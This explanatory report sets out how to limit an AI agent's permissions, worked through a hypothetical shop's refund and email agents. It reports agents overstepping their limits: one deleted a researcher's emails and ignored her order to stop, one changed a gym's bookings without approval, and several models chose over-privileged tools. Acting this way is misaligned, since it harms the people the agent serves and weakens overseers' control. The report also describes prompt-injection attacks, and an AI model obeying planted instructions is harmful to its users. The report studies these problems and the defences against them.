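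Combinations of tools can also cause other kinds of harm. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a database tool cleared for confidential data and a planning tool with weaker controls. Both tools work correctly, but when an agent passes data from the first to the second, the planning tool handles confidential material without the protection company policy requires, even though nothing leaves the company. In an example from *ChainFuzzer* (2026), an agent searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let whoever wrote the web page run code on the agent's machine.

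An agent can also combine data from several tools to infer a sensitive fact that none of them contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) compares this to the "mosaic effect" in intelligence work, where unclassified pieces of information together reveal a secret. In the paper's scenario, the privacy failure occurs while the agent is doing its assigned task, without anyone compromising a tool or manipulating the model. The shop's agent might infer that a customer is ill from her recent orders in one system and a hospital delivery address in another, then mention it in a reply to a relative who shares her account. An inventory of sensitive fields would not include her illness, because no database stores it.

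The shop cannot leave this analysis to the company that supplies its model. In a study of how people use agents, Anthropic examined traffic from thousands of customers one tool call at a time. It could not reconstruct how those calls combined into longer sequences, and could follow whole workflows only in its own product, Claude Code.

### Reach through other agents

Other agents extend the chain because each has its own tools and credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical case similar to the shop's. A company's agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants it broad access at start-up without a thorough review. An attacker compromises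 the component and, because the agent relies on stored approvals, can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The billing and refund agents run in the same poorly separated environment, so the attacker reaches them next.

An inventory of the support agent's own permissions would not include refunds. To find this path, an assessor has to identify which agents read its output or share its environment, and then repeat the inventory for each.

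Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to put a number on such chains, which he calls the compositional blast radius. He arranges a company's resources in a tree, like folders within folders. Two resources in the same team's folder are close together, and two that have only the company-wide folder in common are far apart. The distance between them is

**d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)**

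D is the depth of the smallest folder that contains both resources, with the company at depth zero. F is a factor from 1 to 2, set by the more sensitive of the two resources. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The company chooses the minimum distance between the resources involved for this link to count in the theory. An agent's effective reach includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Parisel sets a separate limit on the greatest distance between any two resources within that reach.

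Suppose the shop splits its refund agent in two. A complaints agent reads emails and customer records and writes notes to a case queue. These are all in the customer service folder. A payments agent reads the queue, checks the balance of the refund account and issues refunds. The refund account is in the finance folder. Both folders are one level below the company, and the customer records and the refund account each have an F of 1.75.

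The complaints agent's own resources are at most 1.75 × 1/8 apart, or about 0.22. But the payments agent acts on the complaints agent's notes, so the complaints agent can effectively reach the refund account. The distance from the customer records to that account is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. If the shop sets both the threshold for links and the limit for each agent at 0.5, the complaints agent passes a review on its own but fails when the reviewer includes the payments agent.

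Parisel's conditions also require explicit permission for every link that counts, and they prohibit certain combinations, such as an agent being able to influence the agent that approves its access. Applied to Anthropic's incident-response agent, the theory could have flagged the Slack connection before the upgrade, because it treats any channel between two agents as influence in both directions. It would probably also flag many connections that never cause trouble.

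Parisel works through an invented company but does not test the method on a real one. The number measures how widely an agent's reach spreads across the organisation, not how much harm the agent could do. An agent with access only to the refund account would score zero, although it could lose 3 million dollars. Parisel acknowledges that the model places reading a resource and deleting it at distance zero from each other, and that it would need further labels to cover financial loss. The result also depends on how the company draws its tree. Moving the refund account into the customer service folder would cut the complaints agent's figure from 0.88 to 0.22 without making the money any safer. The method is more useful for finding connections that a person should examine than for comparing the damage two agents could do.

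### The worst outcome and how long it could last

OpenAI separates three quantities that people often confuse. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can access, do or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after controls take effect. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can finish before another person or system must make an independent decision. The hurried version of the shop's agent has no controls and requires no independent decisions, so it can complete the worst outcome its reachable surface allows.

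If an employee had to approve every outgoing email, the agent could no longer leak data by email on its own. OpenAI discusses a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and points out that approval does not undo the agent's access to sensitive records it has already read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. For example, the shop's agent might copy personal data into the message that accompanies a refund.

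The worst outcome may be an unwanted contract rather than stolen data or an unusually large payment. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices an expiring software subscription and pays to renew it. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised the company to commit to the renewed contract. An agent can also harm people outside the organisation. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change.

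For harm that builds up over time, a simple estimate is

**loss = the smaller of (what is there to lose) and (rate of loss × time until it stops)**

The time needed to stop an agent includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and cutting off the agent's access. OpenAI warns that a token may stay valid after a task ends if the agent has already passed it to another service, and that revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. Noticing the problem can take the longest. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a purchasing agent's privileges and approves payments under its trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate.

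The previous section's thief, who took 99 dollars every ten seconds, would need about three and a half days to empty the shop's 3 million dollar account. If the finance department's software refills the account automatically, the shop could lose far more than that, so the inventory should also include the account that supplies the money.

Without a limit on refund size, a single mistaken request could empty the account. If the payment service refused refunds above 400 dollars, the agent could still empty it with 7,500 refunds, which would take just over two hours at one a second. Staff who check the payments each morning could easily be too late, but an alarm that stopped the agent within five minutes would limit the loss to 120,000 dollars. The agent could leak the customer records even faster. If the lookup tool returns 1,000 records at a time, the agent could read and email all 500,000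 in 1,000 calls, or about 17 minutes at the same speed. The shop might recover some of the refunds, but it could not undo the leak.

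## Granting narrow permissions and enforcing them outside the model

A safety researcher connected an open-source agent to her real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) cites the incident as a sign that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. The instruction may have made deletion less likely, but the agent's access still allowed it to delete messages. The online shop would make the same mistake if it wrote "never refund more than $200" in its agent's instructions and gave the agent a credential for the whole $3 million account.

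### Why the model cannot guard its own permissions

A model usually follows its operator's instructions over those hidden in a customer's email, but this is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success after 100 emails and a 95 per cent chance after 300. A check in ordinary code, such as comparing an amount with 200, gives the same answer every time.

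Models also choose more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes 544 test scenarios that offer a model both weaker and more powerful tools for the same request. The researchers checked that the weaker tools could do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that six of the eleven models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases, and argues that agents should consider privilege when they plan. Better planning would help, but a model that prefers weaker tools can still call the powerful ones.

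The model must therefore be unable to edit or improperly influence the component that decides whether to allow a request. The shop keeps the policy and the code that enforces it under separate accounts, so that the agent cannot use its credentials to change either one. The agent must also be unable to change them indirectly, for example by submitting code to the project where the policy is stored. To keep persuasive text from affecting the decision, the shop bases it on a few structured facts, such as the order number, the amount and the customer's identity, and excludes the customer's free-form text.

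A second language model that reviews requests does not meet this standard by itself, since the email that deceived the first model may also deceive the second. It can still be a useful extra check if it can refuse requests but cannot permit anything the fixed rules forbid. A customer who deceives it then gains nothing beyond what the rules already allowed.

In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, applies the same rule to an agent that reconciles invoices. The agent may read financial records and propose corrections, but it should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment, even if it concludes that doing so would resolve a discrepancy. Karliner's company has a commercial interest in such controls, but his argument doesn't depend on its products.

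### One refund from request to payment

Suppose a customer, Maria, emails the shop to report that a $40 lamp arrived broken. Anyone can forge a sender's address, so the shop asks her to sign in and confirm the order before the agent starts work. A token service then issues a token, which is a credential for this one ticket. It works for 15 minutes, opens Maria's record and no one else's, and permits refunds on her orders up to a total of $200. The shop's policy is short enough to read in full:

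| Requested action | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | It belongs to the customer on the ticket | Allow |
| Send an email | It goes to that customer's registered address | Allow |
| Issue a refund | The order is that customer's, the refund is no more than she paid, and refunds on the ticket total $200 or less | Allow |
| Issue a refund | As above, but the total would exceed $200 | Ask an employee |
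| Anything else | | Deny |

The refund then goes through these steps:

1. The model outputs a call to the refund tool, with Maria's order number and an amount of $40.
2. A gateway between the harness and the shop's services receives the call. The gateway is the policy enforcement point, and the network gives the agent no other route to the payment service.
3. The gateway works out the ticket and the customer from the token. It ignores any customer name the model supplies, since otherwise the model could choose whose record to open.
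4. The gateway sends the details to the policy decision point, a separate program that looks up who placed the order, what it cost and how much the ticket has already paid out.
5. The decision point returns "allow". The gateway records the decision and forwards the call to the payment service.

If the model misread the price and requested a $4,000 refund, the decision point would return "deny", because Maria paid only $40. If she had returned a $350 coffee machine, the decision point would return "ask". The gateway would then hold the call until an employee reviewed the order, and an approval would create a credential for that refund alone. If nobody answered, the refund would not go ahead.

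The limit applies to the ticket's total, so splitting a large refund into smaller ones does not evade it. Two refunds of $99 would go through, but a third would bring the total to $297 and need an employee's approval. The decision point must therefore keep a record of earlier calls. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, criticises existing policy engines because they evaluate each request separately and can only allow or deny it. Tallam proposes further outcomes, such as narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the details of a call or deferring it until some condition holds. In tests of the core of such an engine, each decision took less than ten microseconds, less than looking up the order would take, so checking every call need not slow an agent noticeably.

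These rules work because "issue a refund of $40" has a clear meaning. An agent that operates a web browser may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and a policy can't sensibly allow or forbid a click at a certain point on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that solves part of this problem by checking the messages the browser sends to the website. A message that submits a payment form looks different from one that opens a page, whatever the agent clicked. However, the method needs the cooperation of each site's developers, because the rules for the site depend on information from them.

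### Identity, delegation and the confused deputy

Maria's token identifies the agent as well as the customer. Giving each agent its own identity lets staff tell its actions from an employee's in the records and revoke its access without locking anyone else out. They could do neither if the refund agent used a manager's login.

Clinton places Anthropic's own agents near two ends of a spectrum. Some use a service account, an identity with no person attached that does a single job, such as responding to production failures. Others use the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and accountable for what the agent does with them. Clinton warns that accountability becomes ambiguous in between, when an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems the person is not watching. A token that names both the person and the agent makes the records clearer, but someone still has to be responsible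 for watching what the agent does.

Delegation also raises the question of whose permissions apply. Suppose a trainee at the shop may approve refunds of up to $50, while the agent may issue refunds of up to $200. The trainee asks the agent to refund a friend $150. If the payment service checks only the agent's credential, it will issue the refund, and the trainee will have bypassed the $50 limit.

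Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. A program with broad authority acts on a request from someone with less, and uses its own authority to do what the requester could not. Agents are especially prone to it because they take requests from many people and usually hold more access than any one of those requests needs. The usual remedy is to calculate the agent's effective permissions from everyone in the chain of delegation:

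**E = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ**

Each C is the set of unexpired permissions that one person or program in the chain holds, and E is the set of permissions they all share. The trainee's request for $150 fails because the trainee's limit is $50. If a manager with a limit of $1,000 made the same request, the agent's limit of $200 would apply. Tallam notes that existing engines often keep only one member of the chain, typically the most recent caller, and so lose the information needed for this calculation.

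Maria's case is slightly different because she has no permission to issue refunds. If the shop treated her as the person delegating the task, the intersection would contain no refunds and the agent could not help her. The authority to pay must instead come from the shop's customer service department. Maria's identity then limits the agent to opening her record and refunding her orders.

An agent can also pass on part of its authority. Tallam traces this idea to macaroons, credentials to which a holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. If the refund agent uses a second agent to translate complaints, it can give that agent a version of its token that only allows reading the ticket. The translator cannot remove that restriction to make payments.

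The intersection only partly prevents the confused deputy problem, although Tallam argues that it rules the problem out by design. The calculation limits people in the chain, and the sender of a malicious email usually isn't in it. If a manager asks an agent to deal with her inbox, a stranger's message could still get the agent to use the manager's full authority, up to the agent's own limit. The intersection limits the damage, but the shop also needs data-flow defences to stop the stranger from steering the agent within that limit.

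NIST's work on agent identity was still at an early stage in mid-2026. It had launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and received responses from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others to a request for information on securing agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence was examining how identification, authentication and authorisation should apply to agents, which it said organisations must understand to benefit from them. None of this gives the shop a standard to follow, so for now it has to adapt methods designed for people and conventional software.

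### Keeping the real credential away from the agent

If the agent's working environment holds the password to a payment service, a hidden instruction can make the agent reveal it, and an attacker can then use it from anywhere. Clinton's rule is that this environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, a proxy outside the sandbox receives each request to a connected service and adds the real credential before forwarding it.

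The shop's gateway can do the same. The agent's token is valid only at the gateway, which checks the request and then attaches the shop's payment credential. The gateway must attach this credential only to requests for the payment service, because otherwise the agent could use the gateway to send the credential to an attacker's server. A thief who copied Maria's token would need access to the gateway, would have at most 15 minutes, and could refund at most $200 to Maria.

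Both the expiry time and the spending limit are necessary. A token that lasted 15 minutes but had no limit on the total would allow 90 refunds of $99, one every ten seconds, for a total of $8,910. If tokens had a $200 limit but never expired, every ticket would leave behind a usable credential, and the shop would accumulate about 730,000 in a year. If a ticket takes longer than 15 minutes, the token service can check that the ticket is still open and issue another token, but it must carry over the amount already spent.

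The proxy prevents theft of the credential, but a manipulated agent can still misuse it by requesting anything the policy permits. The proxy also concentrates risk because it holds the credentials for every connected service, so an attacker who took it over would gain more access than any single agent could have given them. It should therefore be small, run separately from the agent and accept only a few kinds of request.

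### Least agency and the guidance behind it

Restricting an agent's credentials leaves open what it should be able to do with its remaining access. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "excessive agency" among the main risks of language-model applications. The corresponding principle, least agency, extends least privilege to limits on which actions a tool allows, how often and where. Clinton describes it as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. Clinton suggests, for example, that an email agent that also reads web search results should by default be able to draft messages but need human review to send them.

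*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels, all of which apply to the refund agent:

- **Tools.** The agent has no tool for changing prices, so the model never receives a description of one.
- **Steps.** It can issue a refund only after it has looked up the order.
- **Details.** The refund goes to the customer who paid, for no more than the price.
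- **Data.** The lookup returns the item, price and delivery date, but leaves out the customer's birthday and phone number.
- **Delegation.** Any agent that it calls on for help receives less authority than it has.

Access control for people often stops at the level of tools. An employee either has access to the customer database or does not, and the company relies on training and the threat of dismissal to prevent misuse. Each level of control beyond that makes an AI agent safer but adds another way to block legitimate work. The same paper therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks prevented.

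Governments and companies largely agree that an agent should have only the minimum capabilities for its current task. After researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published a broad consensus supporting this principle. It adds that these capabilities should change as the task does, and that additional access should require explicit authorisation instead of coming from broad permissions assigned at deployment. Under the guidance, developers of agents should check access before each tool call and limit the rate of calls. Companies that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh authorisation and avoid giving an agent excessive access to the machine it runs on. Cloud providers should supply isolated environments.

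The Singapore guidance covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but explicitly excludes agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. Its permission limits would still restrict such an agent's tool calls, though they were not chosen with a deliberate, capable opponent in mind. The guidance also notes that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation.

### Who writes the policy

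The shop can write its policy in an afternoon because every ticket concerns the same few actions. Writing a policy for a general assistant is much harder. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, "that we're done". The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy in advance because the permissions depend on the user's request.

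If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Its context now contains whatever strangers wrote on the page, so a model that derives the new policy from that context might follow their instructions. Clearing the context first would be safer, but the agent would lose the information it had gathered.

Administrators can set outer limits without knowing each task. In Claude Cowork, an administrator first enables a connection to a service for the organisation, and each user then authorises their own account. Administrators can also remove particular actions, such as deleting, from everyone or from certain roles. But roles are broad, so these limits can leave an agent with more access than a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this excess using 600 tasks at an invented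 company with six departments and 15 types of permission, each weighted by its risk. Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, setting limits for each department removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted access. Adding a model that predicted the permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

The second figure includes permissions that the model removed by mistake, so it overstates the benefit. Noyan compared a small model trained for the purpose with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that received six examples:

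| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks missing at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% |

The small model left less for an attacker to use, but about one task in five would have failed or needed someone to grant more access. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for company use that included wrongly restricting fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, and neither model met it. The small model runs on the company's own computers, and its decisions stay the same until someone retrains it, so it is easier to test than a commercial model that its supplier may update. But both models read the task in ordinary language, so anyone who can alter the task description can obtain extra permissions. The evidence comes from one independent researcher's 100 test tasks, and real requests are probably messier.

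**Users** know what they want but may not want to decide in advance. In Yan's study, people without professional software backgrounds set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. These categories are easier to understand than the names of software tools. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running.

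Rules of this kind also depend on sorting every tool into the right category, because a dangerous tool with a harmless label could escape the rule the user had set for it. Yan built a system that uses a language model to categorise each tool from its description. It matched the human reviewers' full set of action labels for 69 per cent of 100 unseen tools, which Yan had chosen to include difficult cases.

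A model can draft the whole policy for a task, including permitted recipients and amounts. This offers the most precise limits with the least work, but it gives part of the decision back to a model that an attacker might manipulate.

### Progent: a model drafts and a solver checks

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) aims to let a model write an agent's security policy without letting it expand the agent's access unnoticed. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on details such as the recipient or amount. "Forbid" rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

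In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and drafts an initial policy that permits only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding permission to read emails and send Slack messages. After the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting messages to that name.

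Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

A new policy takes effect without approval only if it allows no call that the old one blocked. The restriction to one Slack name meets this condition, but the added permissions need approval. Suppose one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if this deceives the model that writes the policy, its proposal to allow outgoing email is an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

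Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Without Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated policy, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Careful human review of the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

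On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, though slightly fewer with some models. They completed fewer under a policy that never changed, because some tasks need permissions that become clear only during the work. An older defence that removed whole tools before the task began did worse on both security and task completion, because it either blocked a tool the agent needed or allowed every use of it.

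The 1.0 per cent result mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies, because Progent approved every expansion automatically in that test and the solver could not block anything. This setting was meant to represent a careless user. Attacks aimed directly at the policy updates raised the success rate only marginally. The 0 per cent result depends on a reviewer who refuses unlimited permission to send money and rejects malicious addresses.

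*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent because handwritten policies are error-prone and automatic updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions it finds. Only 6 per cent of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so an attentive person could plausibly review them.

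Progent also assumes the user's request is benign and does not address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, in which planted text persuades the agent to book a different but genuine hotel. Progent does not prevent harmful text answers either. The experiments tested only manipulation by outsiders, not honest errors or misaligned goals.

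Some models resisted most of these attacks without Progent. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This supports the claim that training and access limits complement each other, at least for attacks of this type.

### Human approval and its failure rate

Progent's safest setting, Karliner's invoice agent and the shop's refunds above $200 all depend on a person to refuse actions when they should. Yan's experiment gives some idea of how often people do. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third used the "allow", "ask" and "never" rules.

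In the group with rules, 148 of the unrequested actions, about 60 per cent, went ahead. Participants personally approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. The differences Yan reports between the groups imply that about 40 per cent of unrequested actions went ahead when people reviewed everything, and about 46 per cent when the model did. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with fewer prompts did not refuse more. The three designs differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear from the experiment.

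These figures may not apply to the shop. The participants had no money of their own at stake, and they may have considered some of the extra actions helpful. But more than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested, and an employee who sees one bad refund in a thousand has much less reason to stay alert.

People can also become used to approving requests, which security researchers call habituation or approval fatigue. A single simulated day cannot show how this develops over months. Anthropic's study of agent use found that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than new users, but also interrupted them more often. This suggests that some people supervise by interrupting the agent instead of routinely approving its actions. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit fatigue by flooding reviewers with requests or by making a harmful action look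 harmless in its summary.

Requiring approval reduces expected harm in proportion to the share of harmful requests the reviewer stops. If the reviewer lets through 40 per cent of them, an expected loss of $100,000 falls to $40,000. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce it to $16,000 if the two made mistakes independently, but they probably won't if both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent.

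Approval works better when requests are few and the reviewer has independent information. Spending one minute on each of the shop's 2,000 daily tickets would take more than 33 hours and encourage careless approval. Reviewing only refunds above $200 would take 40 minutes if they made up 2 per cent of tickets. The employee should see the order, price and customer's photographs directly from the shop's database, rather than rely on the agent's description. The request should also show what the agent has already received. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that approval decisions rarely take account of the access an agent already holds or how often it has asked.

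The shop can also measure m for itself by occasionally adding a fake refund request that an attentive employee would refuse. If employees approve many of these, the shop should lower the limits or send employees fewer requests, and stop counting approval as strong protection.

### What one ticket can cost, and what 2,000 can

Under the new policy, a bad run of the refund agent can at most open one customer's record, email that customer and refund her up to $200. Previously, it could expose every record and empty the $3 million account. Larger refunds now need an employee's approval. The policy cuts the largest automatic loss from a single run by a factor of 15,000, though the model is just as likely to fail as before.

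This calculation treats each ticket separately, but every ticket goes to the same model with the same instructions. Suppose an update causes the model to approve the largest refund it can for every complaint. Each refund goes to a real customer for a real order, and if every customer paid at least $200, the policy allows them all. The shop handles 2,000 tickets a day:

**2,000 × $200 = $400,000 a day**

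At that rate the account would be empty in seven and a half days. Shorter-lived tokens would not help, because each ticket receives a new one and the proxy would attach the real credential every time. The employees who approve large refunds would not notice, because no ticket exceeds the limit. An outsider who found wording that always produced a $200 refund could share it with other customers and cause the same loss. The total could exceed $400,000, because 2,000 is only the usual number of tickets and the policy does not stop people from opening more.

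## Stopping untrusted text from steering permitted actions

The shop's manager has a second agent, which reads her inbox and sends email for her. A stranger sends her a message containing a hidden instruction to forward her recent correspondence to an outside address. If the agent obeys, a gateway that checks each call separately will not stop it, because the agent is allowed both to read her messages and to send email. Removing either permission would stop the leak, but the agent needs both to do its job. The shop therefore has to control what the stranger's text can influence.

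### Why models confuse instructions with data

Database programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a carelessly written program includes them in its own command. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command.

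Language models have no equivalent separation. A developer can mark the untrusted part of the input, but the model processes the markers, the instructions and the data together. Its tendency to follow the operator rather than a web page comes from training. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to strengthen this tendency, such as further training, filtering the input, or repeating the user's task after the untrusted text. The paper notes that these methods generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

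Sometimes the user wants the agent to act on a request in the data it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an email assistant to reply with whatever information the sender requests. The assistant should then answer a supplier's question about a delivery date but ignore the same supplier's request for a password. Marking the whole message as untrusted does not help the model tell the two apart.

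### Injection rates in 2026

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes test results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

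If the attempts were independent, a 0.2 per cent chance of success on each would add up to about 3.0 per cent after 15. The measured figure is lower, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts on them keep failing. If malicious emails to the shop resembled the benchmark, an attacker who sent 2,000 of them could expect about four to work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection tests. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

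Attack success rates depend heavily on the test conditions. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

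Those safeguards can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without them and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

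### Three designs that restrict the agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose agents that do less. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs, three of which show how much a developer might have to give up.

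The most restrictive design is the **action-selector**, in which the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent of this kind might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. Instructions hidden in the order database cannot affect the model because it never reads the database. The agent cannot handle requests that nobody foresaw, or tasks in which it must read one result before choosing the next action.

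In **plan-then-execute**, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email contains. The agent also cannot revise its plan when it finds something unexpected. Some plans are still dangerous because their steps are too flexible. An agent whose plan is only to search for files and move them could still move a confidential file to a public folder.

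**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model without access to harmful tools. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and the agent then collects the files marked yes. A malicious file can pass as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. This design does not suit tasks that require comparing documents closely, because each stage passes very little information to the next.

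### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, allows much more flexible plans. It uses two models, an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and adds information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go or what it may influence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

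1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the emails, files or web pages that the program will handle.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables that the privileged model does not see.
3. When the program needs to extract information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set form, such as a date.
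4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Labels must survive when the program combines values. If it computes z from x and y, the usual rule is

**sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)**

**readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

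A value computed from other values keeps all of their sources, and only people allowed to read every one of those values may read the result. A summary of a public web page and a private email is therefore private and partly untrusted.

Suppose the manager asks her agent to email Omar, who works in the warehouse, the delivery date from a supplier's latest message. The privileged model writes a program with four steps:

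| Step | Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the supplier's latest message | The message | Supplier | Supplier and shop staff |
| Ask the quarantined model for the delivery date | 14 March | Supplier | Supplier and shop staff |
| Look up Omar in the staff directory | Omar's address | Staff directory | Shop staff |
| Email the date to that address | | | |

The shop's policy allows an email to be sent only if the recipient's address comes from the manager or the staff directory and the recipient is allowed to read the contents. Omar meets both conditions, so the interpreter sends the email.

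Suppose the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the manager's inbox. The privileged model never receives that instruction, so the program has no forwarding step. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and can only return a date. At worst, it returns the wrong date, which the policy would allow.

If the manager had instead asked the agent to send a price list to the address in the supplier's message, the address would carry the supplier's label. A malicious message could contain a competitor's address, and separating the two models would not help, because the program is supposed to send an email at this point. The policy blocks the call because the address comes from the supplier. It would also block a genuine address unless the shop added a way for the manager to approve it.

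CaMeL has to start from a trustworthy request, and the refund agent's customers can't supply one. Maria's complaint about her lamp is the reason for the task, but it is also untrusted text, so the shop must write the request, for example "handle this ticket under the refund rules". The resulting program could look up the order and have the quarantined model classify the complaint as damage, a wrong item, a late delivery or something else. It would refund the price for complaints about damage and send the others to an employee.

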